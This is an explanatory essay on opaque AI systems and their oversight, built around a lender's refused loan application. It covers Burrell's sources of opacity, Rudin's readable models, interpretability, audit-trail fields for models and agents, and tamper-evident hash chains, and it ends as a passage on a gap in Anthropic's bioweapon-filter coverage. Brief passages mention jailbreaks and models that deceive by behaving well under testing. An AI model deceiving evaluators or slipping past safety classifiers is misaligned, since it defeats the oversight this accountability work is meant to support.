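# Audit trails and black-box AI: what logs, tests and interpretability can each establish

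## What makes an AI system a black box

A black-box AI system is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal computation they cannot see or cannot follow. The phrase comes from engineering, where it was a neutral term for any device studied from outside. In AI it has become a criticism, because organisations now use such systems for decisions that seriously affect people. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists credit approval, patient triage and speech moderation as examples. When one of these decisions goes wrong, somebody has to find out what the system did and why.

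Suppose a lender uses a model that outputs a refusal probability for each loan application, and the lender refuses any application above 0.5. An applicant with a low income and high debt gets 0.80, so the lender refuses the application. That last step is easy to explain, because the lender chose the threshold and 0.80 is above it, but how the model arrived at 0.80 still needs explaining.

### Weights and activations

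Suppose the lender's model is a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes these networks as layers of small processing units ("neurons") with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its *weight*.

A neuron does simple arithmetic. It multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, then adds the results. For example, a neuron with connection weights of 0.5 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 1 computes 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5 and passes 0.5 to the next layer. If it received 3 and 2 instead, the sum would be −0.5, and under a common rule that turns negative sums into zero, it would pass on 0. The number a neuron passes on is its *activation*. Weights normally stay fixed after training, but activations differ from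 one input to the next, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that operators rarely save them.

A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the network's weights, adjusting them a little whenever the network makes mistakes until the mistakes become rarer. In ordinary software, a programmer might write a rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and a reader of the code could point to the line. The network has no such line. Whatever it has learned about debt is spread across its weights in a form that no one chose.

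An engineer at the lender can still print out every weight, and every activation for this one applicant. The printout would be complete but would not explain the 0.80, because the numbers have no labels. An activation of 0.5 in the third layer may have to do with debt, or with debt only among people who have recently moved house, or with nothing that has a name in English. Its effect on the output depends on the weights that come after it and on what the other neurons are doing. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. Someone who tracked every molecule in a glass of water would end up with "a mountain of computer tape" and would still have to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. To find the temperature, they would need to have the concept already and know how to derive it from the motion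 of molecules.

### Three sources of opacity

A system is *opaque* to a particular person when it is a black box to them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises Jenna Burrell's 2016 account of three reasons why a system may be opaque: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical skill, and the scale and complexity of machine learning itself.

An AI system can be a black box for three reasons, and all of them can apply to the same loan refusal. The applicant cannot see the model because the lender, or the firm that sold it the model, keeps it as a trade secret. The loan officer may have permission to open the files but cannot read code. The engineer who built the model can read everything, but finds only a very long record of calculations that doesn't explain the refusal.

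Cynthia Rudin (2019) distinguished models that are black boxes because they are too complex for anyone to understand from proprietary models, which are opaque only to outsiders. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge: the people subject to the system, the analysts, or, in what Müller calls deep opacity, analysts who could not possibly know what the system might do. Burrell's division is probably the most useful for oversight because it classifies opacity by cause, and each cause needs a different remedy.

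Against secrecy the remedy is disclosure, though not necessarily to the whole world. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public transparency cannot do the job alone for the most advanced AI, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to see the non-public material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Against lack of skill the remedy is expertise, which the applicant could in principle acquire but will far more often borrow. An auditor with access to the model supplies disclosure and expertise together. Neither does much about complexity. For that the remedy is *interpretability*: methods that describe what a model computes by examining its weights and activations. (Or the lender can pick a simpler model in the first place, if one does the job.)

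Disclosure and expertise do not by themselves make a model understandable, as the language model GPT-2 XL shows. OpenAI built it and published its weights, and few people had more relevant expertise than OpenAI's researchers. Yet *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, reports that in 2023 one of them, Nick Cammarata, managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons.

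That figure has since changed a great deal. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and estimates from a random sample of 500 neurons that about 70% have one main meaning. The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, but the direction is clear. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into single neurons. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed things. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, reports that researchers can concisely describe the roles of neurons in language models and predict when they fire.

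Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this gives a complete picture, since a neuron that makes sense alone may play another part in combination with others. This is the objection that matters for the lender, because a catalogue of what each neuron responds to goes a long way towards explaining how thousands of them together produced 0.80, but does not fully explain it. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand fully how networks work, but Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a substantial shift over the past year towards nearer-term safety work, such as tracing the causes of particular unwanted behaviours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated in February that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", which was fair for whole models but is becoming less fair for their parts.

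### Opaque to whom, and when

Humphreys defined epistemic opacity for computer simulations in science, but the idea applies to neural networks with little change. He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if X does not know at t all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X, given the kind of being X is, could never know them all.

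The definition is relative to a person and a time, so whether the lender's model is a black box depends on who is asking and when. Humphreys writes that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now have to solve approximately by computer, the opacity would disappear. Interpretability researchers similarly hope that better concepts will make some of a model's recorded computation readable to humans. People disagree about whether this can fully succeed. On the strictest reading it cannot, but only for the uninteresting reason that nobody will ever check billions of multiplications one at a time.

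Whether a system is a black box depends on which details are "relevant". Humphreys observes that one mathematician may count a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to bother with. With a lending model, relevance depends on what the person wants to know. An inspector who wants to confirm that the lender used the version its risk committee approved needs a version number and a record of the approval, but not an account of the model's computation. For that purpose the system is hardly a black box. Someone who suspects that the model uses income as a stand-in for the applicant's neighbourhood does need to know how it computes its results.

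*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates *prediction opacity*, which concerns the finished function from inputs to outputs, from *learning opacity*, which concerns how training produced that function. A refused loan applicant faces prediction opacity, while an engineer faces learning opacity when she retrains the model on the next year's loans and finds that it now refuses different people. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses later work in which Humphreys describes "representational opacity" in deep networks, meaning that nobody can tell how the model represents the thing it makes predictions about.

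### Records, audits and access

People can keep good records around a computation even if they cannot follow it. A *log* is an automatic record of an event, such as an input, an output, a model version or an action taken. An *audit trail* is an ordered and protected set of logs, versions and approvals from which someone can follow events afterwards. The term is much older than the current AI debate. One definition in the computer security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, requires a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct the events around a transaction from beginning to end. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) adapt the idea to language models and add human decisions to the record, including who approved a deployment, who waived a check, and on what grounds. They write that such a trail provides traceability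 "but not causal explanation".

An *audit* is a systematic check of a stated claim about a system, by someone who reports the findings to others. A lender can keep a flawless audit trail without anyone auditing the system. Outsiders can also audit a system without the company's trail, as the newsroom ProPublica did with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites ProPublica's work as an example of an audit that exposed racial bias.

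What an auditor can check depends on their access to the model. *Black-box access* means they can only send inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* means they can also read and alter the model's weights and activations. Many evaluators get something in between, such as a model's written reasoning or a sample of internal logs, which Brundage and colleagues call gray-box access. These terms describe the evaluator's access, not how easy the system is to understand. If a lender scored people with a one-line formula behind a web form, outsiders would have black-box access to a very simple system. An engineer with full white-box access to a neural network may still be unable to explain how it produces its outputs.

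Interpretability requires white-box access. One branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to describe a network's internal transformations "in human-understandable language" (Anthropic, 2025). A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a score for how much each input contributed, and it usually takes fewer resources to produce. Some post-hoc methods need only black-box access, which is much of their appeal but also why their accounts can differ from what happened inside the model.

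Transparency and explanation are also easy to confuse. Verma and colleagues use "transparency" to mean the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision processes and context of use. An explanation concerns one decision. The lender could publish the list of inputs, the source of the training data and the overall refusal rate without telling the refused applicant why the output in this case was 0.80. It could also tell the applicant that debt was the main factor and disclose nothing else. Laws and company policies that call for "transparency" do not always make clear which of the two they mean.

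### What the lender can record about the refusal

The lender can record the income and debt figures it received, the date and time, the model version, the model's output of 0.80, the threshold of 0.5 and the refusal that followed, and it can protect the entry against later changes. It can also keep the training data, the tests the model passed before release, and the name of whoever approved its use. These records would establish which version of the model produced an applicant's number, when, and from what figures, which is most of what anyone needs for many complaints.

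A record of inputs and outputs does not contain the steps between the applicant's figures and the 0.80. It does not show whether debt counted for more than income, whether the two mattered only in combination, or whether a somewhat smaller debt would have brought the number under 0.5. It also does not contain the general rule, if there is one, that the network applies to everybody. If the lender kept the exact model, it can recover some of this information by running the application again and saving the activations, or by changing the debt figure and seeing what happens to the output. These experiments require the model as well as the record, and the saved activations explain nothing until somebody can interpret them.

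Overseers of a system like this one reconstruct events, test behaviour, look for the reasons behind a decision, inspect internals, investigate incidents and write requirements for others to meet. For each job, the question is whether a good record of inputs and outputs is enough and, if not, what understanding the model's internal computation would add.

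## Whether opacity calls for governance, for interpretability, or for both

Critics of black-box AI usually object that organisations use it for decisions that matter a great deal to other people, such as who gets a loan, a job or bail. The people affected cannot check the reasons for a decision, and often the people responsible for it cannot either. Critics argue that anyone who holds power over others without giving reasons that somebody can check needs some other constraint. They conclude that organisations using black-box systems need either constraints beyond the ones they have now or systems whose reasons people can check.

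The lender's refusal fits each step. The applicant may lose a house over it, and neither she nor the loan officer nor the engineer can find out why the output was 0.80. A human manager who refused her would normally have to say why, and that duty constrains the manager. She could show that the reason was false, a supervisor could notice that it was illegal, and a manager who expected to be asked would probably take more care. Those checks are lost if nobody can give the reason.

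One way to make up for the missing reasons is to put other checks around the system, such as records, tests, limits on its use and liability for harm. The other is to make the reasons available, through interpretability or by using a simpler model. The critique of opacity doesn't by itself support one over the other, although people who accept it often choose the one they already preferred.

### Governing a system that nobody can explain

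In *The Black Box Society*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2015) argues at length for outside checks on the secret algorithms that firms use to score people's reputations, rank search results and run financial markets. Alan Rubel (2016) points out in a review that Pasquale uses "black box" in two senses, for the recorder in an aircraft and for a system whose workings are mysterious. Companies record a great deal about people, who learn very little about the companies.

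His clearest example of harmful complexity comes from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks relied on computer models of mortgage-backed securities that no individual analyst could understand. People trusted the outputs anyway, partly because a computer had produced them, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

A year after the book, in a post for the London School of Economics, Pasquale asked what regulators could do if they accepted that some models are beyond human understanding. He thought they could still inspect the data that goes in, restrict the settings in which firms may use such models, and regulate the results. In the lender's case, a regulator could do all this without interpreting the model's activations. It could forbid the use of health records and check that the lender complied. It could withhold some licences or public benefits from a bank that cannot tell customers how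 it made a decision. It could also compare refusal rates between groups and act on an unjustified gap, whatever had caused it.

Inspecting the inputs is the weakest of these measures, as Pasquale partly concedes when he mentions proxies. A model that never receives health records may learn much the same information from pharmacy purchases. Regulating results avoids this problem because a gap in refusal rates is visible whichever input produced it. But it protects groups better than individuals, since a lender could refuse the same share of every group and still refuse a particular applicant for a bad reason.

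Rubel's main criticism is that opacity matters for different reasons in different settings. Secrecy in search matters largely because Google dominates the market, and secrecy in employment largely because workers have little bargaining power. Many of Pasquale's own remedies, such as limits on the information employers may use in hiring, are not really about transparency. Rubel then separates two reasons for wanting transparency, and the choice between them affects the remedy. If the purpose of transparency is better results for people, regulation might achieve that without telling individuals anything. If respect for people requires that secret algorithms not govern their lives, a lender owes an applicant an explanation even when its decisions are fair and an explanation wouldn't help her.

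### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would prefer that organisations avoid opaque models in the first place. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she disputes the belief that a model has to be complicated to be accurate. She compares COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules that did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

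A machine learning algorithm called CORELS found those rules. It searches for the list that makes this total as small as possible:

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01 and a list of three rules gets 30% of cases wrong, the total is 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33. A fourth rule that cut the errors to 29.5% would raise the total to 0.335, so the algorithm would leave it out. Checking every possible list would take impossibly long, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

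A short model also has practical advantages. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, though they would see it at once in a list of three rules. She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped far more, because it let the team find mistakes in the data.

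Rudin argues against keeping a black box and adding a post-hoc explanation. She reasons that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original.

Her evidence is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, like income and debt. The lender's data is of this kind, so by her argument the lender should try a readable model before defending the neural network. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. A program that drafts letters and writes code is much harder to replace with a few rules.

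Rudin's way of removing opacity depends on regulation, because she doesn't expect readable models to win on merit. A company can charge for a secret score but can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy, and COMPAS would apparently be readable if its owner published it. She therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law might ban a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

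### Looking inside models that nobody can simplify

Removing the opacity of a large language model means working out what an existing network computes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for doing so in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he traces many of the risks of AI to opacity. He argues that developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour when they don't understand the mechanism that would produce it, and that they can find *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, only by trying them.

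Deception is the hardest case, because outside tests depend on behaviour and a deceptive model might behave well during them. Amodei compares testing for it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody would rely on it. A longer record of inputs and outputs would only add more of the same unreliable evidence.

He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, a check with a high chance of finding tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. As early evidence, he describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is modest support, since the flaw was planted and not every successful team depended on the tools.

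Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach the MRI standard within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also feared that extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready.

In 2025 he did not want governments to mandate such scans, because nobody yet knew what the law should require. He did want them to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He also supported controls on chip exports to China, partly so that democracies could use some of their lead to work on interpretability before building much more powerful systems. Like Rudin, he looked to governance to help remove the opacity.

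### People are opaque too

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) compares AI with human decision-makers to argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard. People often misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer may say that she refused an applicant because of his debts, but she cannot report the process in her brain that led to the refusal, and his unshaven face may have had more to do with it. Judges can give reasons for a sentence, but nobody can inspect how they weighed the factors.

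Zerilli and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the *intentional stance*, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and aims and leaving out the mechanism. People normally accept explanations of that kind from each other. An AI system can provide something similar, for example by telling a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues think this should usually be enough. They object to a 2018 House of Lords committee report that opposed any AI with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation. A rule like that might keep out systems that decide better than people do. (They would accept a stricter standard for AI that was much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.)

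Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. This may be why people demand more of machines.

The objection defeats one version of the critique, that nobody should use a decision-maker whose inner steps are hidden, because that principle would also rule out human loan officers. But it doesn't weaken the case for governance, and arguably strengthens it. Societies deal with opaque human decision-makers through appeals, professional standards, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. If AI deserves the same treatment as people, it should face comparable checks.

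Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for machines because people design them. One of their examples is the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system for controlling the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and it pushed the nose down when that sensor sent a false reading. Saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing would not help an engineer prevent the next crash, because she would need to know about the sensor.

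This shows that explanations in terms of beliefs and aims sometimes leave out too much. Whether it also supports interpretability is less clear, because the dependence on one sensor was part of the design, and engineers can document that. A neural network's design documents would not include everything the trained model had come to rely on, so the case for looking inside the model is stronger.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill grants that people and AI may be equally opaque but thinks that human opacity is safer. He argues that human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so their hidden processes are fairly stable. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill writes that no human decision-maker would turn the universe into paper clips, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others fear that an AI system might do so by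 following its instructions in some strange way. Hill also worries that an AI system might discriminate in new ways that nobody is looking for, whereas people discriminate in ways that others have learned to recognise.

How much this matters depends on how strange the failures are. A lending model with a few inputs can fail in fewer surprising ways than a language model that can operate a computer, so Hill's argument gives a stronger reason to look inside the language model.

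### Scale, shared errors and the chance to run it again

One model can decide about millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court can also affect a whole country, and that higher stakes call for stricter standards whoever is deciding. That seems right, but models also differ from human decision-makers in that copies of a model make the same mistakes.

Suppose an applicant with an irregular income goes to ten lenders. If a loan officer at each one has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing him, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the ten lenders use the same model, and it has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing him, the chance that all ten refuse is 20%. Real loan officers share prejudices and training, so the true gap is smaller, but the differences among them still make it more likely that at least one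 will judge him correctly.

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) mentions that US lenders systematically marketed risky home loans to minorities and that their risk models then failed together in the 2008 crisis. Poorer minority communities bore most of the foreclosures.

Another difference is that a lender can rerun a model on the same application with the debt £1,000 lower, thousands of times if necessary, whereas a loan officer cannot forget an applicant and decide again. In this respect the model is easier to examine than the person, provided that the lender kept the right version and inputs. Kroll argues that engineers can make any computer system reproducible, including one that uses randomness, and that failing to do so when it matters is malpractice.

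Overseers have reason to test a model more thoroughly than a person because the same error can recur wherever the model is used, and they can do so because a model can be rerun. Neither fact creates much need for interpretability. Unfamiliar failures create more need for it, because a tester can run a million cases and still miss a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

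Some medical ethicists conclude that careful evidence of reliability can justify using a system that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium's mechanism remains uncertain after decades of use as a mood stabilizer. Relying on an explanation has also sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't.

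Physicists have been similarly pragmatic in using some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate quantities by repeated random sampling, even though these were inscrutable in practice. Schliesser (2026) recalls Humphreys's observation of their inscrutability in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*.

Some ethicists favor records and tests over interpretability for medical AI, especially where a simpler model would miss more disease. They would have regulators approve a system for particular tasks, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, after tests on varied data and trials against existing practice. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy.

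Much then depends on whether the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. In one well-known study, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. Using the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the network's accuracy, since the patients with asthma in those records would also have received the extra care.

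Defenders of tested reliability reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under current treatment. The mistake, they say, would be to use those predictions to decide who needs treatment, and proper validation would test that use separately. This is a good reply, but it assumes that someone has noticed the difference between predicting deaths and deciding who needs treatment. A readable model makes its odd handling of asthma easy to notice, which is why the researchers in this case preferred a readable model even though it was less accurate.

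Rudin gives a similar example of a neural network that read x-rays using the medical content as well as the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Such a network could pass its tests and then perform worse when a hospital bought new equipment.

A patient who takes aspirin mainly wants it to work, but a refused loan applicant wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake, and she cannot learn that from a model's excellent average record. Even in medicine, the need for explanations depends on how much the system decides. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

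### Inscrutability as an excuse

Kroll, a computer scientist, thinks the critics concede too much to the companies. Even if nobody can follow a system's arithmetic, somebody chose its purpose, its data and its measure of success, and decided it was good enough to use. Those people can explain their choices. When they say the system is inscrutable, they present their own decision as a fact of nature. If they deployed a model without knowing what it was supposed to capture, Kroll would call that malpractice as well.

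He recommends examining a system's design as well as its inputs, outputs and effects on people. Examining the design means asking who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets its goals. He imagines a credit model that learns to rely on the quality of an applicant's clothes. Clothes may well predict repayment, but wearing a good suit does not make anyone more creditworthy, and anyone could borrow one. Competent reviewers should reject the model for that reason, whether or not anyone can explain its individual decisions.

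Pasquale is similarly suspicious of firms that call their models too complex to regulate. He compares their argument to an old line of legal reasoning that let governments grant a benefit and reserve the right to end it without explanation. The US Supreme Court abandoned that reasoning in 1985.

Kroll is persuasive about responsibility. A lender that kept no record of why it chose its model cannot use the model's mathematics as an excuse. But he goes too far when he writes that people can always explain the mechanisms of a system's operation. People can always describe a neural network's arithmetic, but that doesn't explain why the output was 0.80. His approach also works best when a system has a definite purpose, as a lender's model does, because the lender can state that purpose and measure whether the model achieves it. The developer of a general-purpose language model can state its aims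 too, but training also gives the model abilities and habits that nobody specified. Design records would describe what the developer intended and omit these unspecified abilities and habits, which are what worry Amodei.

### Why success at one leaves work for the other

Even if every model were as easy to understand as the three-rule list that matched COMPAS, somebody with authority would still have to set limits on how models are used and enforce them. Anyone can see that the list predicts a 19-year-old man will be arrested, even if he has no prior offences, but this does not settle whether a court may hold him in jail because of his age and sex. A lender that fully understood its model might find that it penalises people who have recently moved house, and keep using it because it makes money. Kroll likewise argues that audits change nothing if the authorities who receive them fail to act.

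Now suppose instead that governance fully succeeded. The lender protects its logs, passes its tests, gets approval for each version of its model and accepts liability for its errors. It trained the model on data from ten years of low interest rates, and then rates rise sharply. Borrowers whom the model rates as safe begin to miss payments. Every entry in the log is accurate, and the tests were sound for the conditions at the time. Regular monitoring would eventually catch the problem, but only after some of the loans had gone bad.

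An engineer who understood the model might have seen that it gave almost no weight to how much a borrower's payments would rise with interest rates, and could have warned the lender before it lost money. She would still have needed someone to watch interest rates, and the log to find the borrowers the lender had already approved.

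## Keeping a record from which a decision can be reconstructed

When a refused applicant complains, or when rising interest rates expose a fault in the lender's model, somebody has to reconstruct decisions that may be months old. Ojewale and colleagues use an imaginary bank to show why this is often difficult. The bank's mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable product to a customer, and investigators need to know which version of the model answered her, which instructions and settings were active, and who approved them. In many companies they would have to piece this together from experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

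To keep a better record, the lender has to include the right facts and protect them from later changes. Investigators must also be able to find the relevant entry among millions and run the model again on what the lender recorded.

### What to write down

The lender could record the refusal like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Decision 48,213 |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Applicant | A-5519 |
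| Figures on the form | Income £1,600 a month; debt £21,000 |
| Figures the model received | Income £19,200 a year; debt £21,000 |
| Model | Version 4.2, with the fingerprint of its file |
| Output | 0.8013 |
| Rule in force | Refuse above 0.5 (risk committee's approval of 12 January 2026) |
| Decision | Refuse |
| Human action | None |

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the model file, and it changes if anyone changes the file. A version number alone would not be enough, because an engineer could replace the file and keep the number. The output has four decimal places because 0.4996 and 0.5004 both round to 0.50, yet the lender would approve one applicant and refuse the other.

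The applicant's figures appear twice because software between the form and the model often alters them. It may convert a monthly income to a yearly one, or fill an empty box with the average for all applicants. If the conversion failed and the model received a monthly income of £1,600 as a yearly one, anyone could find the mistake by comparing the two lines, without understanding the model.

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a database or an email account, and takes a series of steps on its own. Its entry has to be longer because more things can affect what it does. Suppose the lender uses an agent to answer letters from refused applicants, and this one asks how long she has to appeal:

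| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Run 7,304, for applicant A-5519 |
| Request | Full text of her letter |
| Prompt | Version 31 of the lender's standing instructions, full text |
| Model | The provider's name for the exact version |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; seed 1187 |
| Retrieved documents | Appeals policy, full text at the time |
| Tool calls | Opened decision 48,213 (result saved); sent the reply (mail server's receipt saved) |
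| Written reasoning | Full text, where the provider supplies it |
| Output | Full text of the reply |
| Human approval | Officer 27 approved the reply 40 seconds after opening it, with no edits |

The sampling settings matter because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The *temperature* controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely words. The *seed* is the number the software uses to generate its random picks.

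Suppose the reply gives her 14 days to appeal when the real limit is 28. If the saved policy has the correct limit, the model made the mistake. If the saved policy says 14, the lender gave the model an outdated document. If the log recorded only the document's name, nobody could tell which had happened after someone corrected the document.

The record should also include details of the approval, such as how long it took. An approval that took 40 seconds is weak evidence that the officer checked the deadline. Ojewale and colleagues describe a second hypothetical case, in which an assistant drafts doctors' notes and patients then miss follow-up care. Investigators would want to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly any edits.

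The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, has a companion report on agents that includes *auditability* among its ten principles. In that report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. They want developers to build the logging, and deployers to protect the logs and adapt them to the setting. They also want whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents to keep the agents' trails consistent.

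They also want logs to capture the plans an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved documents on its decisions. Software can record that the agent received the appeals policy, but not how the policy influenced its decision. The nearest substitute is the model's written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect how it reached the decision.

Both of the lender's entries depend on earlier events, such as the committee's approval of version 4.2. Ojewale and colleagues would therefore start the trail long before any decision, with the choice of a base model, the data for any further training, the test results, and every approval or waiver. They write that model cards, which are short published descriptions of a model, cover it only as it was at release. Experiment trackers record technical changes closely but often omit who authorised them and why.

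In one proposed design, small programs send events to a store that accepts only additions, and auditors have tools to search it. The code is open source, so the design can be tried. However, the bank and hospital examples are imaginary, and the paper does not measure how much faster or better a real investigation would go.

### Making changes visible

Anyone who controls a database can change its entries, and the lender has a motive to do so if a refusal becomes embarrassing. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. A *hash function*, H, turns any data into a short code called its hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. The model file's fingerprint is a hash.

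In a chain, each new hash depends on the new record and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record i, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the record before it. As an example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 7, add the record, divide by 101 and keep the remainder. The starting value h₀ is 1, and the records are three refusal probabilities in percent, 35, 80 and 62.

The first hash is 7 × 1 + 35 = 42. For the next record, 7 × 42 + 80 = 374, which leaves a remainder of 71 when divided by 101. For the last, 7 × 71 + 62 = 559, which leaves 54. Suppose an employee changes the 80 to 90 after the complaint to make the refusal look less doubtful.

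| Record | Stored hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 42 | 42 |
| 80, changed to 90 | 71 | 81 |
| 62 | 54 | 23 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 81 where the log has 71, which reveals the change. The employee could replace the 71 with 81, but then the auditor would get 23 for the last record, where the log has 54. If the employee also replaced the 54 with 23, the chain would be consistent again and the false record would pass.

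The lender therefore has to put the latest hash out of its own reach, for example by sending it to a regulator every evening. If the regulator holds 54, replacing the stored hashes no longer helps the employee, because the changed log ends in 23. With the toy function he could still cheat by also changing the first record from 35 to 48, which brings the last hash back to 54. Nobody can feasibly find such a combination with a real hash function such as the commonly used SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs instead of 101. Engineers call the chain tamper-evident because it makes changes to records detectable but does not prevent them.

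Sending a hash to the regulator is an example of a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender can also commit to its model. It takes the model file m and a long random number s, which it keeps secret, and publishes the hash c = H(m, s) before the first application arrives. Nobody can work out the model from c. In a dispute, the lender gives m and s to the regulator, who recomputes c and checks that m is the model the lender committed to.

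The random number matters when there are few possible values to guess. If the lender published a hash of only the score, in whole percent, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, proposed using commitments this way to show procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation applied the same rules to everyone and fixed them before it knew whose case it was deciding. Commitments are well suited to this, but they can't show whether the rules are good, since a lender can commit to a biased model as easily as to a fair one.

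Chains and commitments also cannot protect information that was never recorded. If a software fault had kept the refused applicant's record out of the log, the chain would contain only 35 and 62, with hashes 42 and 53, and every check would succeed. If a faulty program had recorded 80 when the model's output was 48, the chain would preserve the wrong number.

The lender can find missing records by comparing the log with something outside it, such as the number of refusal letters its printer sent. To catch false entries, it needs a second source. Bengio and colleagues advise that checks for changes in an agent's behaviour should not rely on the agent's own reports. The mail server's receipt is better evidence that a reply went out than the agent's statement. The people affected can also help, and the companion report cites an OpenAI proposal to give users their own ledger of an agent's actions.

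### Eleven months without flags

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own records and described it in its Risk Report of August 2026. The company uses classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the models.

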